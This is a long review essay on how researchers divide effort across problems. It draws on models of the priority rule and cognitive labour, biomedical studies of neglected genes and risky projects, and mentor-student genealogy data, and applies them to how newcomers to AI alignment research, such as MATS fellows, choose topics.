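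If the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, each chemist's chance is p(n)/n, the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As more people join the better method, each person's chance of winning falls, until someone would do better by switching to the other. In the simplest case, the chemists end up divided between the two methods in proportion to the methods' maximum chances of success.

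Suppose there are 100 chemists, and the two methods have maximum chances of success of 60% and 30%. Each method's actual chance is its maximum times (1 − e^(−0.1n)), where n is the number of chemists using it, so a few dozen people provide most of the benefit. If everyone uses the better method, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure. Prize-seekers split roughly two to one in favor of the better method, which raises the chance to about 89%. A perfect planner would divide them almost equally and raise it by less than one more percentage point.

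Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) explains why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens compares this custom with a scheme that rewards researchers for how much they raise their project's chance of success, the quantity that mattered in the earlier example of an eleventh researcher joining a crowded problem. Both schemes spread researchers across projects, but the priority rule leaves more of them on the most promising one. Strevens argues that this is close to ideal when a second discovery of the same thing adds little benefit.

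In these models, ambition doesn't always lead to crowding, because a newcomer who wants credit has a selfish reason to avoid a problem that hundreds of people are already working on. A forum post, *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, objects that people who seek the truth would look for neglected areas even without a prize. Kitcher allows for such people but calls their outlook an altruistic ideal, different from simply following the best-supported method. Many alignment researchers say they hold something like that ideal, but they would still need to know which areas are neglected and be in a position to work on them.

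Kitcher also found that self-interest can fail to spread researchers across methods. Some methods produce almost nothing until enough people work on them. One person gains nothing by switching to such a method, so in a large community everybody may stay with the popular one. Several people have to move together, and Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can arrange this by taking their students with them. In alignment, mentors who supply projects have a similar power. The separate community of physicists that Wentworth proposes would have it too, if it were large enough to make a neglected approach productive.

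### What researchers would have to know

People in these models know how many others are working on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, suggests picturing the calculation from the viewpoint of a newcomer to a field, but in practice newcomers are the least likely to have this information.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens when researchers don't know what all their colleagues are working on. They simulated 500 researchers choosing between an easier project and a harder one, which needed more people to reach the same chance of success. With full information, most chose the harder project, which was the right division for a group of that size. When researchers could see only about a third of their colleagues, most chose the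 easier project, and when they could see fewer than about an eighth, all 500 did. They didn't see how many others were working on the easier project, so each one overestimated how much they would add to it.

This form of streetlighting can occur even when funders are patient and researchers have no preference for easy work. Technical alignment research has only a few hundred more people than the simulation, and much of its work is public, so a newcomer could in principle find out roughly who is doing what. The simulated researchers also ignore colleagues they cannot see, whereas a real person can use a sample to guess what the others are doing. But guesses based on one's own office or fellowship will be biased, because people who work near each other tend to work on similar things.

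Muldoon and Weisberg also modeled researchers who disagreed about how hard the projects were. In a group of 500, between 1% and 7% chose the wrong project when the two were similar in difficulty, and up to 12% did when they were further apart. These errors were small partly because the researchers' opinions were right on average. If most newcomers to alignment take their opinions from the same few mentors and forum posts, their mistakes will not cancel out.

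Credit may also go to the wrong people. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, simulated news of a discovery spreading through a network of 100 scientists. When two scientists made the same discovery at once, the better-connected one usually got the credit, and the better-connected scientists were mostly those who had been in the field longest. Scientists then chose research programmes partly by where people like themselves had recently received credit, and the community quickly moved away from its best division of 70 people in one programme and 30 in the other. The harm in this example is small, since by the paper's formulas the best division gives a 92% chance of success, against 91% if everyone joins the stronger programme. Still, a newcomer with few contacts has reason to expect less credit in a crowded topic than an established researcher.

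The priority rule is also milder in practice than in Strevens's model. The economists Hill and Stein studied more than 1,600 races to determine protein structures (as described in Kellogg Insight, 2025). Papers that came second received 21% fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6% less likely to be published. If second place still earns a publication, a crowded problem is a fairly safe choice for someone who mainly needs a paper, and researchers have less reason to spread out across problems.

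These models fit alignment worst when it comes to judging whether a problem has been solved. Kitcher assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect", so the prize goes to someone who has solved the problem. Romero (2017) objects that the case for the priority rule depends on published findings being replicable, and that the rule itself discourages replication. Alignment has a more basic difficulty, because researchers can replicate an experiment and still disagree about whether it helps to control a much more capable system. Credit then goes to work that colleagues admire, so competition for it will spread researchers across topics that are already respected and draw nobody to an approach that few people respect.

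### Productive labs and their descendants

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated how rewards change the quality of research. The simulation has 100 honest labs testing hypotheses, 10% of which are true. Labs can publish any new positive result but no new negative ones. Each lab has a power W, its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and a level of effort e, which represents the rigour of its methods. Its chance of wrongly supporting a false hypothesis is W / (1 + (1 − W)e), so more effort means fewer false positives. However, labs that put in more effort also start fewer studies.

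At each step of the simulation, one of the older labs closes, and the most rewarded lab in a random sample of ten founds a new one. The new lab copies the founding lab's methods with small random changes, and no lab decides to cut corners.

Smaldino and McElreath compared a careful lab with a careless one, both with a power of 0.8. The careful lab starts a study in 62.5% of steps and wrongly supports 5% of false hypotheses. The careless lab starts one in 76.5% of steps and wrongly supports 20%. Over 100 steps, about the lifetime of a lab, these rates imply the following output if nobody repeats earlier studies.

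| | Papers | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Careless lab | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 |

The careless lab publishes two and a half times as much as the careful one and makes slightly more true discoveries, but most of its papers are wrong. Its methods are also far more likely to be passed on to new labs. In the full simulation, effort fell steadily and the share of false findings rose.

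Replication slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it. Smaldino and McElreath made the penalty for a failed replication 100 times the reward for the original paper, and effort still eventually fell to its lowest level, even in runs where half of all studies were replications. Some careless labs escape detection by luck, and the luckiest end up with the most credit and the most descendants.

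For evidence from real science, "The Natural Selection of Bad Science" draws on 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved despite decades of advice from statisticians. The figures are consistent with selection for poor methods, but misunderstanding or a lack of money for larger studies could also explain them.

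Other modellers have shown that decline is not inevitable. In Smaldino and McElreath's formula, a lab with perfect power supports every false hypothesis, however much effort it makes. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) reproduces the decline under that assumption. It then changes the assumption so that a diligent lab can avoid false results, and lets labs use theory to choose their hypotheses. With both changes, communities could settle into either good or bad science. Effort also fell in Smaldino and McElreath's runs that held power at 0.8, so this criticism of their formula applies most directly to the runs in which power was free to rise.

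The simulation concerns methods, so it applies to the choice of problems only by analogy. All its labs draw on the same pool of hypotheses, and none can pick an easier subject. Smaldino and McElreath do suggest that people who work for years on a hard problem before publishing could lose their jobs under the same pressure. For this to happen in alignment, productive mentors would have to train more of the next generation, and their fellows would have to keep the habits they learned. The first condition is plausible in a field that admits people largely through fellowships. The second is less certain, because the physicists in Horlings and Gurney's study often left their doctoral topics.

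A full run of the simulation lasts a million steps, or about 10,000 lab lifetimes, but alignment is growing so fast that the people programmes admit this year can change the mix of topics more than the slow replacement of old groups by new ones. Smaldino and McElreath also point out that real careers depend on things besides the number of papers, such as the importance of the topic and the respect of colleagues. In a small field, selectors can read an applicant's work and ask people they trust about it. This protects difficult research only if those people can recognise good work that has not yet produced a result.

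## What publication records show about neglected and risky problems

The models above assume that risky projects fail more often than safe ones but earn more credit when they succeed. Researchers can use publication records to test the assumption about credit, but the records contain little evidence about failure because they leave out projects that never produce a paper.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from biomedicine, where databases list the chemicals and genes that each article discusses. Researchers can therefore count the subjects that nobody has studied as well as the popular ones, which is much harder in a field like alignment.

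### Old and new links between chemicals

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database. They built a network that links two chemicals if the same article mentions both. They also clustered chemicals that often appear together, and these clusters roughly match subfields. They then assigned each link in a new article to one of five strategies.

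| Strategy | What the article links |
|---|---|
| Jump | A chemical that is new to the network |
| New consolidation | Two known chemicals in one cluster, for the first time |
| New bridge | Two known chemicals in different clusters, for the first time |
| Repeat consolidation | A pair in one cluster that earlier articles had linked |
| Repeat bridge | A pair in different clusters that earlier articles had linked |

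Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links repeated known ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps. An article that mentions ten chemicals contributes 45 links, so even a very original article may repeat many familiar pairs. A passing mention can also create a "new" link that nobody meant to study. The percentages are therefore more useful for tracking changes over time than for judging how repetitive a typical project is.

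The shares barely changed in 25 years, although the number of unexplored links rose from 22 times the number of known ones in 1983 to 188 times in 2008. Foster and colleagues also modelled an imaginary researcher who picks links at random, with some types more likely to be picked than others. To match the published record, this researcher had to favour repeats more strongly as knowledge grew.

Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists increasingly concentrate on established knowledge. But the number of possible pairs of chemicals grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals, whether or not the extra pairs are worth studying. Foster and colleagues accept that scientists may be able to dismiss the overwhelming majority of pairs without an experiment, but still think scientists are missing opportunities. Counting pairs can't show whether they are right, because nobody knows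 how many worthwhile pairs remain.

Daniele Fanelli, who studied research practices at Stanford, raised a similar objection to a companion study by the same team. In Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015), Fanelli praised the analysis but said it had not shown that policy made scientists cautious, since they might have had good scientific reasons to choose conservative experiments. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of statistics, added that synthesis and step-by-step progress can matter more than disruptive innovation. Wentworth's critics defended tractable alignment work for much the same reasons.

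### When a risky project pays

To compare rewards, Foster and colleagues classified whole articles. A repeat project contains only known links, a new project contains at least one new link between known chemicals, and a jump project introduces at least one new chemical. Among articles published from 1983 to 2002, repeat projects averaged 8.38 citations within three years of publication, new projects 11.00 and jump projects 12.90.

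A researcher's expected citations are the chance of publishing multiplied by the average for that type of project. Someone who cares only about this number will be indifferent between a new project and a repeat one when

p(new) × 11.00 = p(repeat) × 8.38

where p is the chance that a project produces a publication. Dividing 8.38 by 11.00 gives 0.76, so a new project is worth choosing only if its chance of success is at least 76% of the repeat project's. For a jump, the same calculation gives 0.65. The last column below supposes that 80% of repeat projects succeed.

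| Project | Mean citations | Break-even rate, relative to repeat | Break-even rate if 80% of repeats succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 1.00 | 80% |
| New | 11.00 | 0.76 | 61% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 0.65 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to succeed this often, and conclude that repeating known work is the better way to collect citations. This is a judgment, since they had no data on failed projects. They acknowledge this in the preprint, but in its abstract they state without qualification that the extra reward does not make up for the risk. They repeat the claim in the abstract of the 2015 published version, reprinted in crimhappens' *American Sociological Review 80(5)* (2015), and specify there that the risk is failing to publish.

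The break-even rates also apply only to researchers who don't mind risk. If satisfaction instead rises with the square root of citations, as it did with rewards in Gross and Bergstrom's example, and every article gets the average for its type, the rates rise to 0.87 for a new project and 0.81 for a jump. They would probably be higher still if the calculation included the variation in citations, which is greater for riskier work. Newcomers may not be able to expect the average, since some of the extra citations may come from the skill or resources of the people who attempt risky projects.

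Counting only three years of citations probably makes original work look less valuable than it is. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They treated an article as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier article had combined, and gave more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%, but less likely to be there in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals. A hiring committee that judges a young researcher's recent papers by their citations will therefore undervalue some of the best ones, even if the counts are accurate.

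Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists occasionally take on risky work, despite its poor average rewards, for a chance at extraordinary recognition. They identified 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and examined 241,176 articles from the 30 years before the awards. These articles contained more jumps and new consolidations than usual. The increases were small in absolute terms but substantial for such rare strategies.

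Winners of the most elite prizes more often found new links within a cluster, perhaps because an established community was there to notice them. Horlings and Gurney gave the same reason for wanting to be first in a crowded area. This evidence suggests that researchers can become eminent without leaving a popular subject.

A list of prizewinners, like the interviews with eminent scientists, leaves out people who gambled and lost, so Foster and colleagues could not tell whether the winners took more risks, chose better ones or were luckier. The preprint calls gambling for exceptional impact "the most plausible explanation" of the risk-taking they observed. The published abstract, which also draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory of science as a competition for standing, calls it "a compelling explanation". The more modest wording is appropriate, because curiosity could also lead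 people to attempt risky work.

### Why most genes get little attention

It is easier to compare attention with importance for genes, because biologists have a nearly complete list of them and some evidence about which ones affect health. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) combined 36 data sources and tried to predict how many papers had been published about each human gene.

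Their model predicted the ranking of genes quite well from 430 physical, chemical and biological features, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Using just 15 of these features worked almost as well. They included the length of the gene, how much of its product certain tissues contain, and whether the protein carries a signal that often marks it for release from the cell. Many of these features affect how easily a laboratory can study a gene with traditional methods. Adding the number of papers on related genes in other organisms raised the correlation to 0.87.

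Genes reported earlier also tend to get more study. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Some genes belong to families of close relatives with numbered names, such as AKT1 and AKT2, and the first member of a family usually had more papers than the second. Because the two genes are so similar, comparing them helps separate the effect of early discovery from differences in biology, although scientists may have found the first one earlier because it was more abundant or had stronger effects.

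Popular genes are also more important on average. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to be sensitive to damaging mutations or to have a known statistical link to a human trait, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that too much research goes to genes that are already well known.

The gap between these numbers doesn't measure how much research is misplaced. Both measures of importance are yes-or-no, so a gene with a large role in many diseases counts the same as one with a slight effect on a single trait. Sensitivity to mutation, one group of features that predicted attention, is also itself a sign of importance. The spending data are stronger evidence of misplaced research. A gene's own features, together with the dates of the first papers on its relatives in other organisms, predicted spending by the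 National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding thousands of details about known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73, and using those details alone gave just 0.43.

The gene C1orf106 illustrates the delay. Zimmer (2018) recounted in the *New York Times* that scientists found it in 2002 and linked its variants to inflammatory bowel disease in 2011. It took until 2018 for a team to show that the gene's protein helps hold intestinal cells together, which gave researchers a new lead for treatments.

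### How attention makes a problem easier

Biologists have sensible reasons to stay with familiar genes. *Hidden in plain sight*, a review of proteins whose function is unknown, notes that specialists must narrow their work to a manageable range and move on to an unknown gene only when they have a strong lead. Stoeger told Zimmer that people who study well-known genes have a head start over those who must first build tools. So a gene can be easier to study because many people have already worked on it, and the first person to study a neglected gene has to do work that later researchers can skip.

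*Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* (Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues, 2023) mapped about 100,000 articles onto yeast's 6,691 protein-coding genes. Just 235 genes accounted for about 45% of the literature. Research on a gene tended to accelerate once about 30 articles had discussed it. Genes that first appeared in the literature after 2000 took about 14 years on average to reach that stage, longer than most people spend on a doctorate and a postdoc combined. Those that went on to become much more popular took only about three more years to do so.

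Tantoso and colleagues also found that the number of yeast genes appearing in the literature for the first time fell from about 300 a year in the late 1990s to about 30. Part of this decline was inevitable, since by 2023 only 640 genes had never appeared. But another 4,120 genes accounted for only 12% of the literature, so researchers still had many barely studied genes to choose from.

Researchers in a new and urgent field can inherit the same habits. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* compared the early pandemic literature with experiments that had searched the whole genome for relevant human genes. Researchers were ignoring the genes these experiments identified, unless the genes had been well studied before the pandemic. The comparison was made early, and follow-up work takes time. Still, an influx of scientists with an urgent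 goal had not been enough to redirect attention. They probably brought familiar questions and tools, as people who come to alignment from machine learning may do.

### The cost to a junior scientist

Northwestern University's *Human Genes*, an account of a study by Stoeger and colleagues, reports that doctoral students and postdocs who focused on poorly understood genes were 50% less likely to become independent researchers. This is the most direct evidence here that neglected problems are bad for early careers.

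In the comparison behind this figure, described in the paper's supplement, Stoeger and colleagues sorted junior authors by how much attention the genes in their papers had received in earlier years. Those who worked on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to become independent. The difference between the middle fifth and the most-studied fifth was much smaller. A newcomer therefore seems to give up little by avoiding the most popular genes, as long as they don't choose one that almost nothing is known about.

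The study counted people as independent once they had at least two papers as last author, the position biologists usually give the head of the laboratory. Someone who took a good job at a company and stopped publishing would count as having failed. Students also don't choose genes at random. Laboratories that study obscure genes may have less money or fewer contacts, which would harm their students' prospects whatever they worked on. The 50% figure is an association, and choosing a different gene could change a particular student's chances by much less.

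By contrast, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) found in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* that papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations than papers on popular ones since 2001. At times, papers on the least popular genes were three to four times as likely as those on the most popular to be among the most cited. Stoeger and Luís Amaral worked on both this study and the study of ignored genes, so the contrast is unlikely to come from rival groups with different views.

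Both findings can be true if the difficulty comes before publication. A student who must make new reagents and develop a new protocol may publish late or not at all, while anyone who succeeds finds an interested audience. Journals may also demand more striking results from papers on unknown genes, which would raise those papers' average citations. As in Foster and colleagues' data, the figures cover only published work, so they leave out the people whose choice of problem set them back most.

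### The lamppost dispute

In *Far away from the lamppost* (Oprea, Jan and colleagues, 2018), nine researchers replied to the study of ignored genes by Stoeger's team. They agreed that biologists neglect thousands of genes, but thought the study had overlooked programmes already addressing the problem. Funders prefer proposals based on existing knowledge, so genes can stay unknown because nobody gets the money to study them. Public programmes were trying to change this by producing data and research materials for everyone to use. One international project, which breeds mice that each lack a particular gene, had already investigated 47% of the 500 neglected genes that Stoeger's team had listed as promising.

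In their *Reply to "Far away from the lamppost"* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues welcomed these programmes but doubted they were enough. About 18,000 genes were neither on their own list nor covered by the main NIH programme. That programme had recently offered up to seven grants, each for at most $100,000 and one year, and recipients might have to build their tools from scratch.

Richardson and colleagues later showed why better data may not be enough. They examined experiments that test thousands of genes at once and asked at which stage the neglected genes get overlooked. The experiments might rarely detect them, the experimenters might detect them but emphasise others, or later researchers might not follow them up.

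Most of the loss of little-studied genes happened between the experiment and the finished paper. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a significant change in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. Those 161 were much better studied than the rest. Articles that cited these studies showed the same bias toward well-known genes or a slightly weaker one.

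The gap between 18,295 and 161 is less dramatic than it sounds, because nearly all of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes qualified in some experiment, and no abstract could list them all. More important, the few genes the researchers named were so often familiar ones. Richardson and colleagues could not tell whether people dropped the others during the analysis, in follow-up experiments or while writing. They suggest a trial in which researchers name randomly chosen genes in some abstracts, to test whether a mention alone attracts later work.

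These results suggest that ease of observation doesn't fully explain what researchers study. Their instruments had detected the neglected genes, but they chose to write about others. An alignment researcher who runs a broad experiment on a language model could likewise report the behaviour that colleagues already discuss and leave a stranger one in the supplementary data.

### Young scientists, new ideas and changes of direction

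Other records contradict the view that newcomers are timid. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) used the text of biomedical articles published since 1946 to find when ideas first appeared and who took them up early. Papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. The teams most likely to try them had a young first author and a more experienced last author, much like a fellow working with a mentor.

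But trying a new idea doesn't always mean working on a neglected problem, since a young scientist who quickly adopts a fashionable technique may be one of hundreds doing so. Both groups of findings could therefore describe the same people, who are quick to use new methods but reluctant to choose subjects without an audience. If this is also true in alignment, newcomers could crowd a new topic within a year or two even if they aren't conservative.

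Researchers who later move to a different topic tend to produce work with less impact. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far each of millions of papers and patents departed from its creators' earlier work. Impact declined steeply as the distance grew. This penalty appeared in nearly all fields and at every career stage, and it has increased over five decades. It also applied to researchers who turned to COVID-19 from distant subjects.

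The penalty weakens the argument that people can start with an easy project and take on a harder problem later. It also applies to the physicists Wentworth wants to recruit, since they would be moving far from their expertise. Their mathematics might still make the move worthwhile. Hill and colleagues also measured success mostly by impact on other researchers and inventors, and a paper could reduce the danger from AI without attracting many citations. They found that the penalty persisted for junior researchers, though it should matter less for them because they have less specialised knowledge to leave behind.

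AI tools may add to the clustering. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 41.3 million papers to compare natural scientists who used AI in their research with those who did not. AI users published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But the range of topics they studied was about 5% narrower, and later papers that built on their work engaged less with one another. One explanation is that AI helps most where there is already plenty of data.

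Scientists who adopt AI may have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with, so the tools probably don't account for the whole career advantage. Most of the papers also predate today's AI agents, which can write code and run experiments for subjects that have no ready-made tools. These agents might make neglected problems easier to start on. But they could speed up work on established benchmarks much more, because it is easy to check whether a score has improved.

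### From genes to alignment problems

The benefit of shared tools probably carries over best to AI alignment. An interpretability researcher can use published code, trained models and standard tests, while someone with an unusual theoretical question may have to begin by defining the terms. This would make popular topics attractive even to a newcomer who cared only about importance. Researchers could check this by seeing whether more papers appear on a topic after someone releases good tools for it, although people also build tools for topics that are already becoming popular.

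The measurements of neglect carry over less well to alignment. In their reply to critics, Stoeger and colleagues remarked that biology is probably unusual in letting people measure their ignorance, because it has a list of genes. Alignment has no such list, so a count of papers can show that one named topic has more work than another, but it will miss any problem that nobody has described. Biologists can also use genetic data to find signs of importance that don't depend on a gene's popularity, whereas alignment researchers have to rely mostly on arguments and expert opinion, which popularity may influence.

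The career numbers don't transfer directly to alignment either, because people can reach a permanent job much sooner there than in biology. Researchers lose less time when a shorter project fails, but they also have less time to build tools for a neglected problem. Alignment researchers can post partial or negative results on a forum, so fewer projects have to end with nothing to show, if employers give some credit for such posts.

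Fellowship programmes are well placed to supply the missing data on failure. MATS fellows, for example, write research plans before anyone knows how their projects will turn out. If MATS compared several years of these plans with the papers, posts and jobs that followed, it could estimate how often risky projects fail and what happens to the people who attempt them.

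## What records of mentors and students show

A newcomer who starts on a mentor's project may work on the mentor's subject for years or soon leave it. The first project matters more if most alignment fellows stay, because a fairly small number of mentors then largely decide what the next generation studies. Nobody seems to have followed alignment researchers closely enough to find out which is more common. In several older sciences, though, researchers have combined decades of records of who trained whom with publication databases.

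### Measuring distance from a mentor

In *Exaptation*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied topic divergence, or how much a student's research topics differ from the mentor's. They covered chemistry, neuroscience and physics from 1960 to 2021, using mentorship records from the Academic Family Tree, a crowdsourced website. The abstract mentions more than 500,000 students, but the paper describes about 500,000 mentor-student pairs among some 80,000 scientists, so there are far fewer separate careers than the abstract suggests.

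For each pair, they gathered the papers that either person had written and linked two papers if any later paper cited both. Papers cited together usually concern similar subjects. An algorithm then sorted each network into clusters with many links inside and few between them. A cluster of at least ten papers counted as a topic.

R is the fraction of a student's topics that the mentor never worked on. A student who shares three topics with the mentor and adds one has an R of 1/4. R ranges from 0, when the student works only on the mentor's topics, to 1, when the student works on none of them.

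Most elite students, meaning the top fifth by citations, worked on some of their mentor's topics and added others. Students who worked only on their mentor's topics were more common in the whole population than among the elite. Students who worked on none of those topics were rare in both groups and slightly rarer among the elite.

R compares a student with one mentor, not with the rest of the field. A student who leaves a mentor's neglected subject for a popular one has a high R, so a field could have very independent students and still be crowded.

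### Starting at the edge of a mentor's work

Xing and colleagues also divided each mentor's topics into primary and secondary ones. A topic is primary if its share of the mentor's papers is above the median share for that mentor's topics. If a mentor wrote 60% of their papers on one topic, 25% on a second and 15% on a third, only the first is primary.

They then checked where students ended up with more citation impact than their mentors.

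| Field | In neither kind of topic | In secondary topics only | In primary topics only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 60% | about 37% | 1% | 2% |
| Neuroscience | 61% | about 37% | 1% | 2% |
| Physics | 56% | about 37% | 1% | 5% |

Around 40% of students overtook their mentor in the mentor's secondary topics, but only 3% to 6% did so in the primary ones. Part of this gap comes from how the topics are defined, because a mentor has written less on a secondary topic and is easier to overtake there. Students also earned the smallest share of their impact from their mentor's primary topics. Xing and colleagues suggest that these topics have little room left for newcomers, but students also worked on them less, which would lower the share anyway.

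In their first ten years, students in general gained about as much impact from primary topics as from secondary ones. Later, they gained more from secondary topics. The students who eventually surpassed their mentor's total impact had concentrated on secondary topics from the start.

Xing and colleagues measured the distance between papers in each network to find out how much divergence goes with the most impact. Two papers that a later paper cites together are one step apart, and two papers that connect only through a third are two steps apart. A pair's divergence is the average distance between the student's papers and the mentor's. In all three fields, students' lifetime impact rose with divergence up to a point and then fell. This pattern held after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as the mentor's citations and the student's early output. All these factors, including divergence,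 explained only 16% to 20% of the variation in impact, so divergence is a weak predictor of any one student's lifetime impact.

Writing papers with a mentor in the first five years was associated with higher lifetime impact in chemistry and neuroscience, but doing so later was associated with lower impact. In physics, where students write more with their mentors early on, even the early joint papers were associated with lower impact. Sharing collaborators with the mentor was associated with higher impact in all three fields. Students can apparently benefit from a mentor's contacts long after writing with the mentor has stopped being useful.

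These are correlations, which could arise because able students both diverge more and attract more citations, or because mentors give the most freedom to the students who need the least help. The comparison also uses citations twice, to decide which papers count as close and to measure each person's impact. A later version of the paper adds a measure of divergence that uses only the wording of titles and abstracts.

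The study also leaves out most failures. It includes only scientists with at least 20 papers, and the regression behind the adjusted curve uses only students whose careers lasted at least 30 years. Someone who tried a new subject, published three papers and left science is not counted, which probably makes divergence look safer than it is. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* that students from large research groups do better if they stay in science but are less likely to stay. A study of only those who stayed would show the advantage of large groups but miss the higher dropout rate.

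### What future prizewinners pass on

If mentors teach research taste, their students should do well even on subjects the mentor never studied. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) looked for this effect among 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

Good students seek out good mentors, so a simple comparison of mentors' students would not separate talent from training. Ma and colleagues therefore matched mentors who later won a prize with mentors who did not but had similar records until then. They matched on 11 attributes, including citations, papers, number of students and university rank. They then looked at the future prizewinners' students who had graduated before the prize.

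Both groups of students found first jobs at similarly ranked universities. For about ten years, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year against 37 for the other group. After that they overtook the others. With other factors held constant, their odds were about 2.1 times as high for winning a prize and 1.4 times as high for election to the US National Academy of Sciences. An employer who compared the two groups after three or four years would have preferred the one that did less well in the end, and alignment programmes and employers usually decide sooner than that.

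Ma and colleagues think these mentors pass on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together because it is hard to write down. Their examples include how to select problems and frame questions. But they did not measure this knowledge, and a mentor who has become famous can also help former students by nominating them for prizes. The raw advantage was about as large for students who graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize. That makes the mentor's fame a less likely explanation, although a nomination can come decades after a doctorate.

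Students also did better when their topics differed from their mentor's and when they wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. The regression coefficients imply that an extra 10 percentage points of joint papers was associated with about 24% lower odds of a prize, while a smaller estimate in the paper's text implies about 14%. Neither estimate shows that joint work does harm. People who leave research soon after a doctorate could skew the comparison, because they have written nearly all their papers with their supervisor, mostly on the supervisor's topics, and don't win prizes. Xing and colleagues largely avoided this problem by limiting their regression to long careers.

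Mentors may not recognise which students will do best. Ma and colleagues cite an older survey of 62 highly productive mentors, who overwhelmingly said their most successful students were those whose careers closely resembled their own.

### Combining two mentors

In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 trios in the life sciences, mostly in neuroscience, each made up of a trainee, a doctoral mentor and a different postdoctoral mentor. They counted trainees as successful if they went on to train at least one other researcher, and 60% never did. They measured how similar two people's research was by comparing the words in their abstracts, leaving out papers the two had written together.

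Trainees were more likely to succeed if their two mentors worked on different things and their own early papers resembled the work of both. Liénard and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of combining separate bodies of knowledge. In the full statistical model, only the difference between the mentors' work and the similarity of the trainee's papers to the postdoctoral mentor's work still helped predict who stayed in research.

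By one measure, the number of people the two mentors trained per decade improved the model's predictions about eight times as much as the difference between their subjects did. Each additional person the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade raised the odds of success by 8.9%. The final model used only 2,109 trios, because many others lacked dates or publications or had finished too recently. It also counted someone who took a good research job at a company as having left academia.

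Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields. They found that students whose supervisors had diverse expertise were more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none. Combining distant subjects therefore resembles the risky projects in the earlier models, and advice to find two dissimilar mentors suits people who can recover from failure.

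### Do the three studies agree?

In all three studies, successful students tended to have something their main mentor lacked, whether a new topic or a second mentor's knowledge. The studies differ on how far a student should move from the mentor. Ma and colleagues found that more difference went with more success, but they fitted a steady trend, so they couldn't have found a peak beyond which success declines. Xing and colleagues found such a peak. Liénard and colleagues found that closeness to the postdoctoral mentor helped trainees.

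Differences in what the three studies measured may explain much of the disagreement between them. Liénard and colleagues measured who stayed in research, while the other two studies mostly compared the later achievements of people who had stayed. All three sets of results would fit someone who works on problems close to a mentor's until they have a secure job and then moves away. However, no study followed the same people through both stages and included everyone who failed.

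None of these studies measured how important the problems were either. For alignment, they mainly suggest that having a mentor choose the first project need not harm a newcomer, especially if the project is at the edge of the mentor's work. Taking on a promising idea that the mentor has no time for is a different start from working on a piece of the mentor's main research programme. MATS does not report how many of its projects are of each kind.

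### Mentors and subjects at MATS

MATS has added mentors much faster than it has added fellows. The early figures come from Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) and a later MATS retrospective, and the 2026 figures come from MATS.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

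A newcomer in 2026 could therefore meet a wider range of views than one in 2023. But many of the new mentors share employers, and several mentors in the largest stream may supervise the same project. Some mentors also train many people. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has worked with about 60 fellows. If all of them are among the 527 alumni MATS counted before its autumn 2026 cohort, he has helped train more than a tenth of the programme's graduates.

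Nanda also teaches fellows a rule for choosing problems. They identify the obstacles to a good outcome when human-level AI arrives, then work on the parts that "can be tractably studied on today's models". Wentworth might call the second step streetlighting, though his critics would consider it sensible prioritisation. Fellows could apply the rule to subjects that Nanda never works on, so comparing their topics with his would miss this influence.

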